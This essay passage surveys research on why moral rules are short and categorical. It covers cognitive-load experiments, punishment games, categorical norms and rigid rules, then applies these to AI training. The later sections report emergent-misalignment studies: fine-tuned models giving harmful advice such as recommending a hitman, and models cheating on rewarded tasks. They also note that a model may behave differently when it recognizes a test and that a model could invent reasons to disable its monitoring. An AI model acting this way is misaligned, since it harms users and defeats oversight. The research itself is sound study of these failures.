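Ng and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which a difficult memory task made people more reluctant to act but no more sensitive to norms. A researcher using ordinary trolley problems could easily have mistaken that reluctance for rule-following.

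### Whether refusing to push counts as following a rule

Quinlan and Cohen argue that researchers can infer a person's reasoning from their answer only by assuming that people use only the kinds of reasoning being studied, that each kind always leads to one particular answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose half of the participants in an experiment choose to act and half don't. Researchers usually conclude that half reasoned as utilitarians and half followed a rule. But everyone might have answered at random, or tried to do the most good and often made errors. Another problem is that many of the dilemmas may not offer a choice between a utilitarian option and a deontological one. Five professional philosophers who examined a widely used set judged that fewer than half did.

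Quinlan and Cohen prefer a theory that Cohen helped to develop, in which a single process compares how much people value each option. Evidence builds up until one option wins, and people take longer when the values are close. The theory explains reluctance to push the man as a bias toward inaction, not the result of a separate moral system. They report that it accounts for over 90% of the variation in experimental data. They have a stake in the dispute, but their criticism of the usual labels doesn't depend on this theory being right.

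The labels are a particular problem for the argument about AI because sacrificial dilemmas offer a choice between two simple rules. "Don't kill anyone" and "save the larger number" are both short, and neither takes much working out when the choice is between one life and five. Even a large effect of memory load would therefore not show that limited thinking makes morality simpler. A doctor comparing ten patients has far more to consider, which is why the clinic's queue saves so much effort. A better test would burden volunteers' memory while they chose between following the queue and comparing the patients.

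Two experiments that were larger than most also offer little support for an effect in either direction. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög et al., 2016) reports an experiment with about 1,100 participants, in which people under time pressure gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of dilemmas and people who had to wait before answering did so for 45.3%. The difference was not significant. A separate experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of memory load.

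### Time pressure and punishment

People also uphold moral rules by punishing those who break them, which may take more thought than obeying a rule. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) studied such punishment with a two-player game in which each player cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gains 10 cents. If only one does, the defector gains 20 cents and the cooperator loses 10. In the first experiment, players could then spend up to 5 cents to take ten times as much from their partner. The researchers defined moral punishment as a cooperator punishing a partner who had defected.

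In that experiment of 206 people, a five-second limit on each decision made moral punishment less likely and made people more likely to punish partners regardless of what they had done. In a second experiment of 508 people, a 30-second pause for thought made moral punishment more likely. Hurried people therefore seem to have been worse at enforcing cooperation. If people fall back on moral rules when they can't think, they should have enforced those rules at least as well when hurried.

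In a third experiment, with 527 people, the effect of a pause depended on what people were told to think about. Those told to consider their own profit punished defectors less than those told to consider fairness. Studies of the ultimatum game have found conflicting results. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can reject the offer so that neither gets anything. Some studies found that people with less capacity to think rejected more offers, while others found that they rejected fewer or found no difference. Rejecting a stingy offer costs money, as punishment does, but it combines punishing the partner with refusing to cooperate, so the games may not measure quite the same thing.

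### Seconds of load and years of learning

All these experiments alter how people use moral ideas they already have. Remembering a pattern of dots while reading about a trolley problem may slow a student's reasoning or change the answer, but it can't change how the student learned, years earlier, to value human life. Ng and colleagues point out that such experiments can show how much mental effort a judgment takes, but not the content of the thinking behind it. Even a large effect would have been weak evidence about which values a limited learner acquires.

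The weak results also don't rule out that cognitive limits shape moral rules earlier in life. A child with little experience and a small working memory might learn a short rule because they couldn't manage a longer one. By adulthood, the rule could be so familiar that a deadline or memory task wouldn't change how the person applies it, even though a cognitive limit had shaped it.

The experiments also can't show what people would do with far more capacity. A 30-second pause gives volunteers more time, but not a larger working memory or the knowledge of Hare's archangel. The experiments therefore compare people who have ordinary human limits with people whose thinking is slightly more limited.

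For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a five-second deadline is a cap on how much reasoning it can write before it answers. A cap imposed after training might change the model's answer to a trolley problem, but it wouldn't change the model's parameters or any values stored in them.

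## Evidence on how human moral rules spread and are enforced

People learn most of their moral rules from others, who learned them the same way. Researchers who study this history have proposed several reasons why moral rules are short, most of which would still apply to people with perfect memories.

### Rules that solve problems of cooperation

A rule may be short because the problem it solves has a short solution. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) that morality is a collection of such solutions. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions.

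Suppose two people want a field worth 10 points, and each has an even chance of winning a fight over it. The loser would lose 20 points, so fighting would give each an average of −5. If both follow the rule "whoever had it first keeps it", the owner gets 10 and the newcomer gets nothing, which is better for the newcomer than fighting. Neither would do better by thinking longer. Curry and colleagues point out that many animals also respect prior possession.

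To test their theory, they searched an archive of anthropologists' reports for passages about morality in 60 societies from around the world. Of the 3,460 paragraphs they found, 761 contained a moral judgment of at least one of the seven behaviors, which gave 962 judgments. All but one were favorable. The exception was a report that the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

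The coders counted even a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made approval easy to find. The reports covered an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviors per society. The study is therefore good evidence that societies rarely condemn these behaviors, but weaker evidence that every society praises all seven.

If Curry and colleagues are right, human morality consists of seven values that can conflict. The reports included nine conflicts between helping family and helping one's group. Curry and colleagues believe that a single criterion, whether a behavior promotes cooperation, explains all seven. But people can love their families and be loyal to their groups without caring about cooperation in general, just as Yudkowsky's chocolate eaters don't care about spreading their genes.

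Rules that support cooperation can also differ widely between societies. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity, and they cite a survey of 168 societies in which 90 considered it legitimate for a family group to avenge a wrong. In 38 societies it was a moral duty. Differences in memory are unlikely to explain this variation.

### What survives being taught

Rules might also become simpler as people pass them on. Researchers study this through iterated learning, in which each person learns a behavior from somebody who learned it the same way. Most of this work is about language. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes a 2008 experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues that began with 27 random strings of letters. Each string named a moving shape, such as a bouncing square of a certain color. A participant learned the names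 and then typed them from memory, and the researchers taught the results, mistakes included, to the next participant.

Mistakes in a language tend to survive if they are easy to learn. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports that in computer models, this makes the language steadily easier to learn. Learners in these models usually encounter only part of the language. According to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, random languages can't be passed on intact this way because each name has to be learned separately, but languages built from reusable parts can, because learners can work out names they have never heard.

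The same thing could happen to a moral code. Suppose a clinic has fifty rules, and each new group of nurses learns them only by watching the previous group. If each rule has a 90% chance of coming up while the new nurses are watching, about 45 rules survive the first handover and about 17 survive the tenth. A general principle such as "treat whoever will benefit most" is more likely to survive, because nearly every case illustrates it. But if somebody writes the fifty rules in a handbook, all of them can survive, even though the nurses' memories are no better.

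The need to communicate also limits how simple a language can become. A language with one word for everything would be the easiest to learn, but nobody could communicate with it. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) uses simulations and laboratory experiments to show that linguistic structure comes from a trade-off between compressibility, which learning favors, and the ability to express different meanings, which communication favors. A moral code would face a similar trade-off if people needed it to distinguish between an accident and an attack, or a loan and a gift.

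This explanation does give limited minds a role. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), Cornish, Dale and colleagues asked participants to memorize a set of sequences and recall them one at a time. Each participant's recalled sequences became the next participant's training material. The sequences developed statistical patterns like those of language, even though the task involved no communication. Cornish and colleagues attribute these patterns to the way people remember sequences in chunks.

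The effects of small memory limits can therefore add up over many generations, even if taxing someone's memory for a few minutes hardly changes their moral judgments. This is some of the best support for the claim that human rules are simple because human cognition is limited. However, the participants were learning strings and sequences. Moral rules are also subject to disagreement, self-interest and enforcement, any of which could make them longer or shorter.

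### Punishment can keep almost any rule in force

People will pay to punish others who have done them no harm. In experiments that the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published in 2004, almost two-thirds of bystanders spent their own money to punish a person who had shared money unfairly with somebody else. The less that person had shared, the more severely bystanders punished them. In 2006 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that experiments in 15 societies had found some willingness to pay for punishment in every society, but the amount of punishment varied greatly.

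Punishing rule-breakers is hard to explain, because it leaves the punisher worse off while everyone benefits from the better behavior. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) presents a model of how it could have evolved even in large groups. In the model, helping others puts the helper at a disadvantage however many people help, but the disadvantage of punishing becomes small once nearly everyone obeys, because there is hardly anyone left to punish.

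Punishment can also enforce rules that do nobody any good. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson made this point with a mathematical model in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). Suppose a village requires everyone to wear a red hat on Tuesdays. A villager loses 1 point by wearing the hat, 2 by punishing a bareheaded neighbor, and 5 by being punished. If the villagers also punish anyone who fails to punish, each person does best by wearing the hat and punishing those who don't. The rule can last indefinitely, although every villager would be better off without it.

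The same arithmetic applies to a much longer rule, such as one requiring a different hat for each day and each kind of weather. Punishment can therefore explain why people keep following a rule, but not why the rule is short.

### Two witnesses and a clear line

People often punish together, which may be the missing part of the explanation. A villager who confronts a thief alone risks a beating but is fairly safe in a crowd, so each person wants to punish only if others will too. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Why norms are categorical* that this favors yes-or-no rules over rules that depend on degree. For example, governments have a norm against chemical weapons, but no comparable norm against killing more than a certain number of civilians. Some of Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that chemical weapons would be more humane than conventional ones at Iwo Jima,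 but the norm makes no exception for such cases.

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to punish a third for killing civilians. If the other joins in, punishing is worth 3 points more than holding back. If the other doesn't, punishing is worth 7 points less. The expected gain from punishing is

*3 × chance that the other joins in − 7 × chance that it doesn't*

This is positive only if the other government is more than 70% likely to join in.

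Suppose the rule is to punish anyone who kills more than 100 civilians. Each government makes its own estimate, which may be wrong by up to 10 in either direction. If one government's estimate is exactly 100, the other's is equally likely to be above or below 100. The other government then has only a 50% chance of joining in, so the first should hold back.

It should hold back at any estimate below about 104.5, where the chance reaches 70%. But the other government can work this out too, so it will also hold back below 104.5. That becomes the new threshold, and a government whose estimate is slightly above it now has the same doubt as before. The threshold moves to about 109, then 113.5, and keeps rising until neither government punishes anybody. More accurate estimates would only slow this down. With errors of at most 1, the threshold would rise by about 0.45 at a time.

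A ban on chemical weapons avoids the problem if inspectors can reliably tell whether anyone has used them. Hoffman and colleagues give an example in which the weapons are used in 20% of cases and each side's inspectors are wrong 5% of the time. If one side's inspectors find traces, the chance that the other side's inspectors have found them too is

*(0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05²) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.79*

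That is above 70%, so both governments can follow the rule.

| What one government observes | Chance that the other joins in | Expected gain from punishing |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of exactly 100 deaths | 50% | −2.0 |
| Traces of the weapon, inspectors wrong 5% of the time | 79% | +0.9 |
| No traces, inspectors wrong 5% of the time | 6% | −6.4 |
| Traces of the weapon, inspectors wrong 10% of the time | 65% | −0.5 |

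A yes-or-no rule also fails if the evidence is too unreliable, as the last row shows. Rules with a few distinct levels are an intermediate case. With ten levels of harm and errors of at most one level, Hoffman and colleagues find that a threshold can last only if the required chance is between 33% and 67%.

The governments in this example calculate perfectly, but they can't enforce the numerical rule because neither knows what the other has seen. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that simply adopted whatever had worked best so far, and these too ended up either always punishing or never punishing. In this model, then, people need simple rules even if their thinking has no limits.

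A queue in a doctor's waiting room is easy to enforce because everyone can see who arrived first and knows that the others can see it too. A rule of treating the sickest first would be harder to enforce, because severity is a matter of degree and patients who suspected the doctor of favoritism would find it hard to agree on a complaint. The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban made a related argument in 2013 about bystanders who have to take sides in a quarrel. If bystanders support their friends, they may split into two evenly matched camps and fight. If they always support the stronger person, that person can become a tyrant. But if they oppose whoever broke a known rule, they all end up on the same side without giving anyone permanent power.

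The argument applies only when people need others to join in. A shopkeeper deciding whether to drop a dishonest supplier can judge the dishonesty on as fine a scale as she likes, because her decision doesn't depend on what other shops do. Fehr and Fischbacher's bystanders could each punish alone, which may be why they adjusted their punishment to the offense.

### Does the size of the harm matter to people?

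Some direct evidence comes from experiments in the supplement to *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, by Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues. The researchers gave 501 people short stories about wrongdoing and varied the amount of harm. In one story, a government executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders. In another, a student stole an item worth between $2 and $20. Each story also had a version with no wrongdoing, and each person read at most one version of any story.

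The first execution raised ratings of moral wrongness by 1.38 points on the researchers' scale, but each additional execution made no measurable difference. Stealing a $2 item raised the ratings by 2.28 points, and each further $2 added only 0.03. Readers also expected the drugstore's owner to be about equally pleased with employees who reported a small theft and those who reported a larger one.

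This fits the theory, but the design may exaggerate the effect. Each participant read about either one execution or ten, and those who read about one could reasonably give it a very high rating. The same people might have rated ten executions as worse if they had read both stories.

Yoeli and colleagues also ran a game with 578 people. Participants met or read about a player who had chosen between a fair die and one that favored the player. Some participants could pay to punish this player, while others could pay to escape the result of the roll. When the player had chosen the unfair die, the size of the possible loss had more effect on payments to escape than on payments to punish. So people could consider the size of a loss, and did so more when only their own money was at stake. The study was too small to show whether the size of the loss and the unfairness of the die differed in this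 respect.

### Excuses that nobody can check

A rule with no exceptions can also protect people from false excuses. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) start by observing that people are good at judging exceptions. Most people would forgive a diabetic who cut in line because they urgently needed sugar. Yet many rules don't allow such judgments. For example, drivers have to stop at red lights even on empty roads.

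Lie-Panis and colleagues give the example of two roommates who agree to clean whenever each thinks it is their turn. This is efficient, because a roommate who is ill can skip a day. But a roommate can claim to be overworked when they are just lazy, and the other can't tell the difference. If they agree instead that one cleans on Sundays and the other on Thursdays, a missed day clearly breaks the agreement.

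In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a shared project and then meet strangers who decide whether to trust them. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people have a real hardship that prevents them from contributing, and 120 of these are trustworthy. Trusting a stranger is worthwhile only if at least half of such strangers return the favor. If nobody can fake a hardship, 60% of the people with an excuse are trustworthy, so accepting excuses makes sense.

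Now suppose that 240 of the other 800 people shirk and 40% of them get away with a false excuse. That adds 96 untrustworthy people to the 200 with a real hardship. Only 120 of these 296 people, or about 41%, are trustworthy, so strangers should stop accepting excuses even though most of the excuses are true.

The resulting rule is wasteful because it pressures people to contribute even when contributing hurts them more than it helps everyone else. But it can sustain cooperation where a flexible rule would collapse. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect strict rules among strangers and flexible ones among friends. They also expect people to excuse visible hardships, such as late pregnancy, more readily than hidden ones, such as early pregnancy. They present a model and no new data, and they accept that rules can also save mental effort.

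Following strict rules may also make a person more attractive as a partner, because someone who will break a promise whenever that would do more good overall is a risky friend. In 2016 the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported that people placed more trust in someone who refused to sacrifice one person to save several than in someone who approved of the sacrifice, and were willing to entrust the person who refused with more money.

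### Reducing morality to one principle

None of these pressures leads people to derive all their rules from a single principle. Doing so seems to be a habit of particular cultures. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes asking twelve groups about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody. In one story, a man has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority, 73%, tolerated this. They often said the act disgusted them but was permissible because nobody got hurt.

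Haidt also interviewed working-class adults outside a McDonald's a few blocks from the campus. When they called an act wrong and Haidt asked why, many paused or stared, as if the answer were too obvious to state. Haidt contrasts the Western search for universal principles with the *Analects* of Confucius, which collects sayings and stories about particular relationships and can't be summarized by a single rule.

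The students presumably had brains similar to those of the people at the McDonald's, but their education had taught them to justify a moral judgment by pointing to harm. Even the students may have had many other values, since someone can tolerate an act without caring only about harm. The interviews make it risky to assume that minds naturally arrive at utilitarianism, Ngo's main example of value systematization, when they think harder. A language model might still pick up the students' habit, because philosophers and other educated people have written much of the text about moral principles.

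### Which of these pressures act on AI

A network in training can imitate the rules that these pressures produced without being under them. If a model consistently favors respecting queues, this may be because people in waiting rooms once needed a rule they could all see.

Rules also spread differently between networks. Engineers can copy what a network has learned, as Griffiths notes, so a code of fifty rules loses nothing when it is copied. But developers sometimes train a new model on an older model's answers, which is more like Kirby's experiment. If those answers illustrated only some of the older model's rules, the others could be lost, even if the new model had plenty of room to store them.

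The closest counterpart to enforcement is the developer's need to predict and check what a model does. A developer who tells a model never to disable its monitoring software can treat any violation as a fault. If the rule were "don't disable it without a good reason", the developer would have the same problem as the roommates, because somebody would have to assess the model's reason each time, and a model with bad aims could invent one. People who grade a model's answers may also resemble the two governments. If their employer rewards them for agreeing with one another, they have a reason to prefer criteria with clear yes-or-no answers.

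Developers can test a model more thoroughly than roommates can test each other. They can run the same model thousands of times, with real excuses and false ones, and look for patterns in its behavior. If such tests are reliable, developers can reasonably give the model more discretion. But if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, they still have to guess how it will behave outside one.

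Two leading developers now combine firm rules with judgment guided by explanations. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The document replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic also asks Claude to put safety first in most conflicts, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This reasoning resembles Lie-Panis and colleagues' prediction that people will prefer strict rules when they can't be sure whom to trust.

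In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including honesty and care. It kept firm boundaries but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

Both companies therefore give their models more room for judgment while keeping strict rules where they think rules are most needed. Neither company cites a shortage of parameters as a reason. A model trained this way might follow a few short rules very reliably because its developers needed rules they could check, and its ultimate values could still be simple or complicated.

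## Experiments on what people and networks learn from examples

A learner has to pick up a moral rule from particular cases. An adult scolds a child for knocking over another child's tower of blocks, or developers train a network on a request paired with the answer they want. Neither case settles how far the rule extends. People often infer narrow rules from a few examples, while networks trained on thousands of narrow examples sometimes behave much worse in general.

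### Inferring how far a rule extends

The scolded child could conclude that it is wrong to knock over towers, or more broadly that it is wrong to let them fall, even by standing by while a friend kicks one. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that children could choose between such rules by the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain how people learn words. When several rules fit the examples, the principle favors the one that covers the fewest cases, because a broader rule would probably have produced more varied examples.

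Suppose the narrow rule covers 10 situations, and the child does the damage in all of them. The broad rule covers those 10 and another 30 in which the child allows the damage. If the examples are a random sample of violations, each act of doing damage has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn under the narrow rule and a 1 in 40 chance under the broad one. Each such example therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by four.

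| Examples, all of doing damage | Chance of narrow rule, if both seemed equally likely at first | Chance of narrow rule, if the broad one seemed nine times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 2 | 94% | 64% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |

This calculation does not depend on limited memory. A child who remembered every scolding perfectly should reach the same conclusion, with more examples to support it. Nichols and colleagues use the principle to explain why people learn rules that a utilitarian would reject, since a utilitarian considers a fallen tower equally bad no matter who lets it fall. Other researchers attribute such distinctions to emotion or an innate moral grammar.

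People sometimes need even less evidence than the table suggests. In Ayars and Nichols (2017), *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, a single example of somebody deliberately causing an outcome was enough for participants to infer that a rule applied to causing the outcome but not to allowing it. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to be of this kind because most of the rules they have learned are, though an innate bias could also explain the result. Similarly, experiments and computer models by Partington, Nichols and Kushnir indicate that ordinary statistical reasoning can lead people to infer rules that bind only the members of one group, without any deep-rooted tribal bias.

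A person who learns this way collects many narrow rules but still needs a way to decide what to do when none of them applies. In *Rational rules*, Nichols gives a statistical account of how people also learn a principle of liberty, which says that whatever the rules don't forbid is allowed. With that principle, a short list of prohibitions covers every situation.

### Values learned from reward and punishment

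In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett separately proposed that people also learn moral values as animals learn habits. Both borrowed a distinction from reinforcement learning. A learner can plan by predicting the consequences of each act, or it can store a value for each act and adjust that value after every reward or punishment:

*new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)*

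Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for hitting, each scolding counts as −10, and the learning rate is 0.3. After three scoldings, the value is about −6.6. If the child then hit people without being scolded, the value would climb back toward 0. But a child who avoids hitting never gets that experience, so the value stays at about −6.6. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may likewise keep pressing after it has eaten its fill.

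Cushman uses this to explain the footbridge dilemma, arguing that pushing people has a bad stored value from childhood and flipping switches has none. In an experiment published in 2012 by Cushman and colleagues, volunteers performed pretend harms, such as striking a fake leg with a hammer, knowing that nobody would be hurt. Their blood vessels constricted more than those of volunteers who watched the same acts or made similar harmless movements. The aversion seems to attach to the act itself, although performing an act may also make people imagine its usual results more vividly.

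Stored values save thought, as the argument from bounded cognition implies. But a person acquires them one act at a time, and so could end up with separate aversions to hitting, lying and cutting in line, with no single value underlying them.

### What a training step does to a network

Gradient descent has no separate entry for each act, since every step can shift all the parameters. The size and direction of each shift come from the gradient, which lists how much the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. The effect on any other task depends on how far the two tasks' gradients agree:

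*fall in error on task B ≈ step size × (gradient for A · gradient for B)*

The dot means multiplying the gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. In a network with only two parameters, the gradient might be (2, 1) for writing insecure code, (2, 0) for giving bad medical advice and (−1, 2) for using bad grammar. With a step size of 0.01, one step of training on insecure code lowers the error on insecure code by 0.05. It also lowers the error on bad medical advice by 0.04, which means the network gets better at giving it. The error on bad grammar doesn't change.

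A network can store another rule without the effort a person feels. A training step takes the same computation whether the network has learned ten exceptions or ten thousand. Training penalizes only what its designers chose to measure, usually the error and sometimes the size of the parameters.

Because each step is short, training tends to end near where it started, and tendencies that the new examples don't disturb can survive. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training on harmful examples. On 1,414 everyday questions, the retrained models' harmlessness scores still had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the original models, which had not yet been trained to be safe assistants. This is modest support for what Ngo calls conservatism. Earlier tendencies aren't guaranteed to survive, however, and Zhang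 and colleagues also discuss catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier behavior.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user said she was tired of her husband, for example, it recommended hiring a hitman. It gave harmful answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues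 first reported the effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. A person might similarly infer that somebody who secretly plants flaws in a client's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but would have no reason to infer this about somebody who writes flawed code for a class at the teacher's request.

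Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every area produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini had a similar effect, although the training supplied only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

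Later studies found the effect in many other models. According to Betley and colleagues, Turner and others produced it in models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, at rates of up to 40%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misalignment from 0% to 40.7%. Language models had written most of the bad examples in these studies, but Zhang and colleagues produced broad misalignment with chemistry answers that people had posted online. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones.

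The effect varies widely between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured the fraction of the possible worsening that occurred across eight kinds of bad behavior. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Turner and colleagues had found that larger models were mostly more susceptible, but Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size. The two newest models were the least affected. The fine-tuning method left an important part of 48 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers unchanged, which may explain its low average.

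### Why the broad change wins

Limited storage can't explain these results. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so even a model with 0.5 billion parameters can hold about 1.8 billion bits. Marking each of 6,000 training requests separately for a bad answer would take 6,000 bits, the capacity of about 1,700 parameters. A condition such as "only when writing code" would take far fewer bits.

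One might object that fine-tuning often has less capacity than the model itself. Many of these studies used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Its rank determines how many are added. If training too few parameters caused the broad disposition, a higher rank should make the disposition narrower.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. They compared how often a model gave unsafe answers inside and outside the area it was trained on. After they converted the percentages to positions on a bell curve, the two rates followed a nearly straight line, whose slope measured how readily the behavior spread. In Qwen2.5-14B, training all the parameters instead of a LoRA adapter changed the slope by at most 0.13. Penalizing large parameters made equally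 little difference.

The location of the change mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 if they changed only the bottom three layers, which process the input first, and 0.37 if they changed only the top three. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 10% of do-it-yourself questions when half of its medical answers are unsafe. If further training raised the medical rate to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one. Because they changed three layers in both cases, the difference comes from which layers they changed. Flattery, the other behavior they studied, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

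A model can show the effect without any change to its parameters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put eight examples of bad advice in a model's prompt, written as earlier answers by the assistant. About 32% of the model's scored answers to other questions were misaligned after financial examples, and about 34% after sports examples. When the same advice appeared in the prompt as documents, the rates were about 1%.

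If a network has room for a narrow rule, something other than limited capacity must explain why gradient descent doesn't produce one. Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing the narrow solution with the general one. They found that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues judged the general solution much easier to reach because it was more efficient and more stable. It was more efficient because a change of a given size to the model reduced the training error further, and more stable because the error rose less when researchers disturbed the solution with random noise.

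Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying how the step size rose and fell during training. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, no schedule meaningfully improved behavior outside that domain without raising training error. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have settled into essentially the same solution.

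The size principle would have overwhelmingly favored the narrow rule. All 6,000 examples in the original experiment concerned code, so a person who took them as a fair sample of the cases a rule covers would hardly conclude that it also covered marriage advice. People and networks probably differ here partly because of what training measures. Fine-tuning of this kind usually scores only the answer, given the request, and ignores how likely the request was. It therefore doesn't penalize a broad rule for covering thousands of situations that never came up. If both rules produce the same insecure code, they get the same score, and training favors whichever requires the smaller change to the network.

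Which change is smaller depends on what the network has already learned. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models on habits such as mentioning goblins in every answer, giving each model one of 15 standing instructions during training. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while some of those learned under stranger instructions did not spread. Habits tended to stay narrower when the instruction moved the model's internal activity further from its activity under default settings, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

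Zhao and colleagues also kept a habit narrow on purpose. They rewarded a model for solving problems in a setup that allowed cheating, and it then cheated 42% to 55% of the time under various instructions. Adding a penalty for drifting from its default behavior cut this to at most 0.2% and kept the gains in accuracy. So engineers can get a network to learn a narrow rule by penalizing the broad one, which would be impossible if the network lacked the capacity for the narrow one.

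### Room to memorize

Arithmetic is a cleaner way to test whether networks generalize because they are short of storage. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division with numbers that wrap around at a prime, as hours wrap around at 12. Some networks memorize the practice problems first and get new ones right only much later, a pattern researchers call grokking. Others get both right at about the same time. A natural guess is that a network memorizes first as soon as it has room to.

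The prime 113 gives 12,656 possible problems, and Song and Ye used half for training. Memorizing 6,328 answers at about 6.8 bits each takes about 43,300 bits. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize them.

Networks with more capacity than that still learned division immediately. They memorized first only if they were large enough to memorize random answers about as fast as they could learn to divide. For each of ten primes, Song and Ye measured both speeds separately and used them to predict the network size at which grokking would begin. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the observed sizes, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction.

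Speed of learning therefore seems to matter as well as capacity. Some of the smallest successful networks had slightly too few parameters to memorize everything, so that shortage may have helped push them toward the general rule, but it can't have done so in the larger ones. It is uncertain how far this extends to values, because the networks were tiny and division has an exact rule that covers every case. Song and Ye's tests with deeper networks were inconclusive.

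### How general the misbehavior is

Some researchers think that talk of a general evil disposition is exaggerated. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts with its activity on the training examples. Prompts further from the examples tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. One would expect this if the effects of training on one task spread mainly to tasks that use the same parameters in the same way. Changing the format of the examples while keeping their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

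Li and colleagues also doubt that different bad examples produce the same internal change. One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the activity pattern associated with its misalignment cut this rate to 1.30%. Removing the corresponding pattern found in a version trained on insecure code instead raised the medical model's rate to 15.28%.

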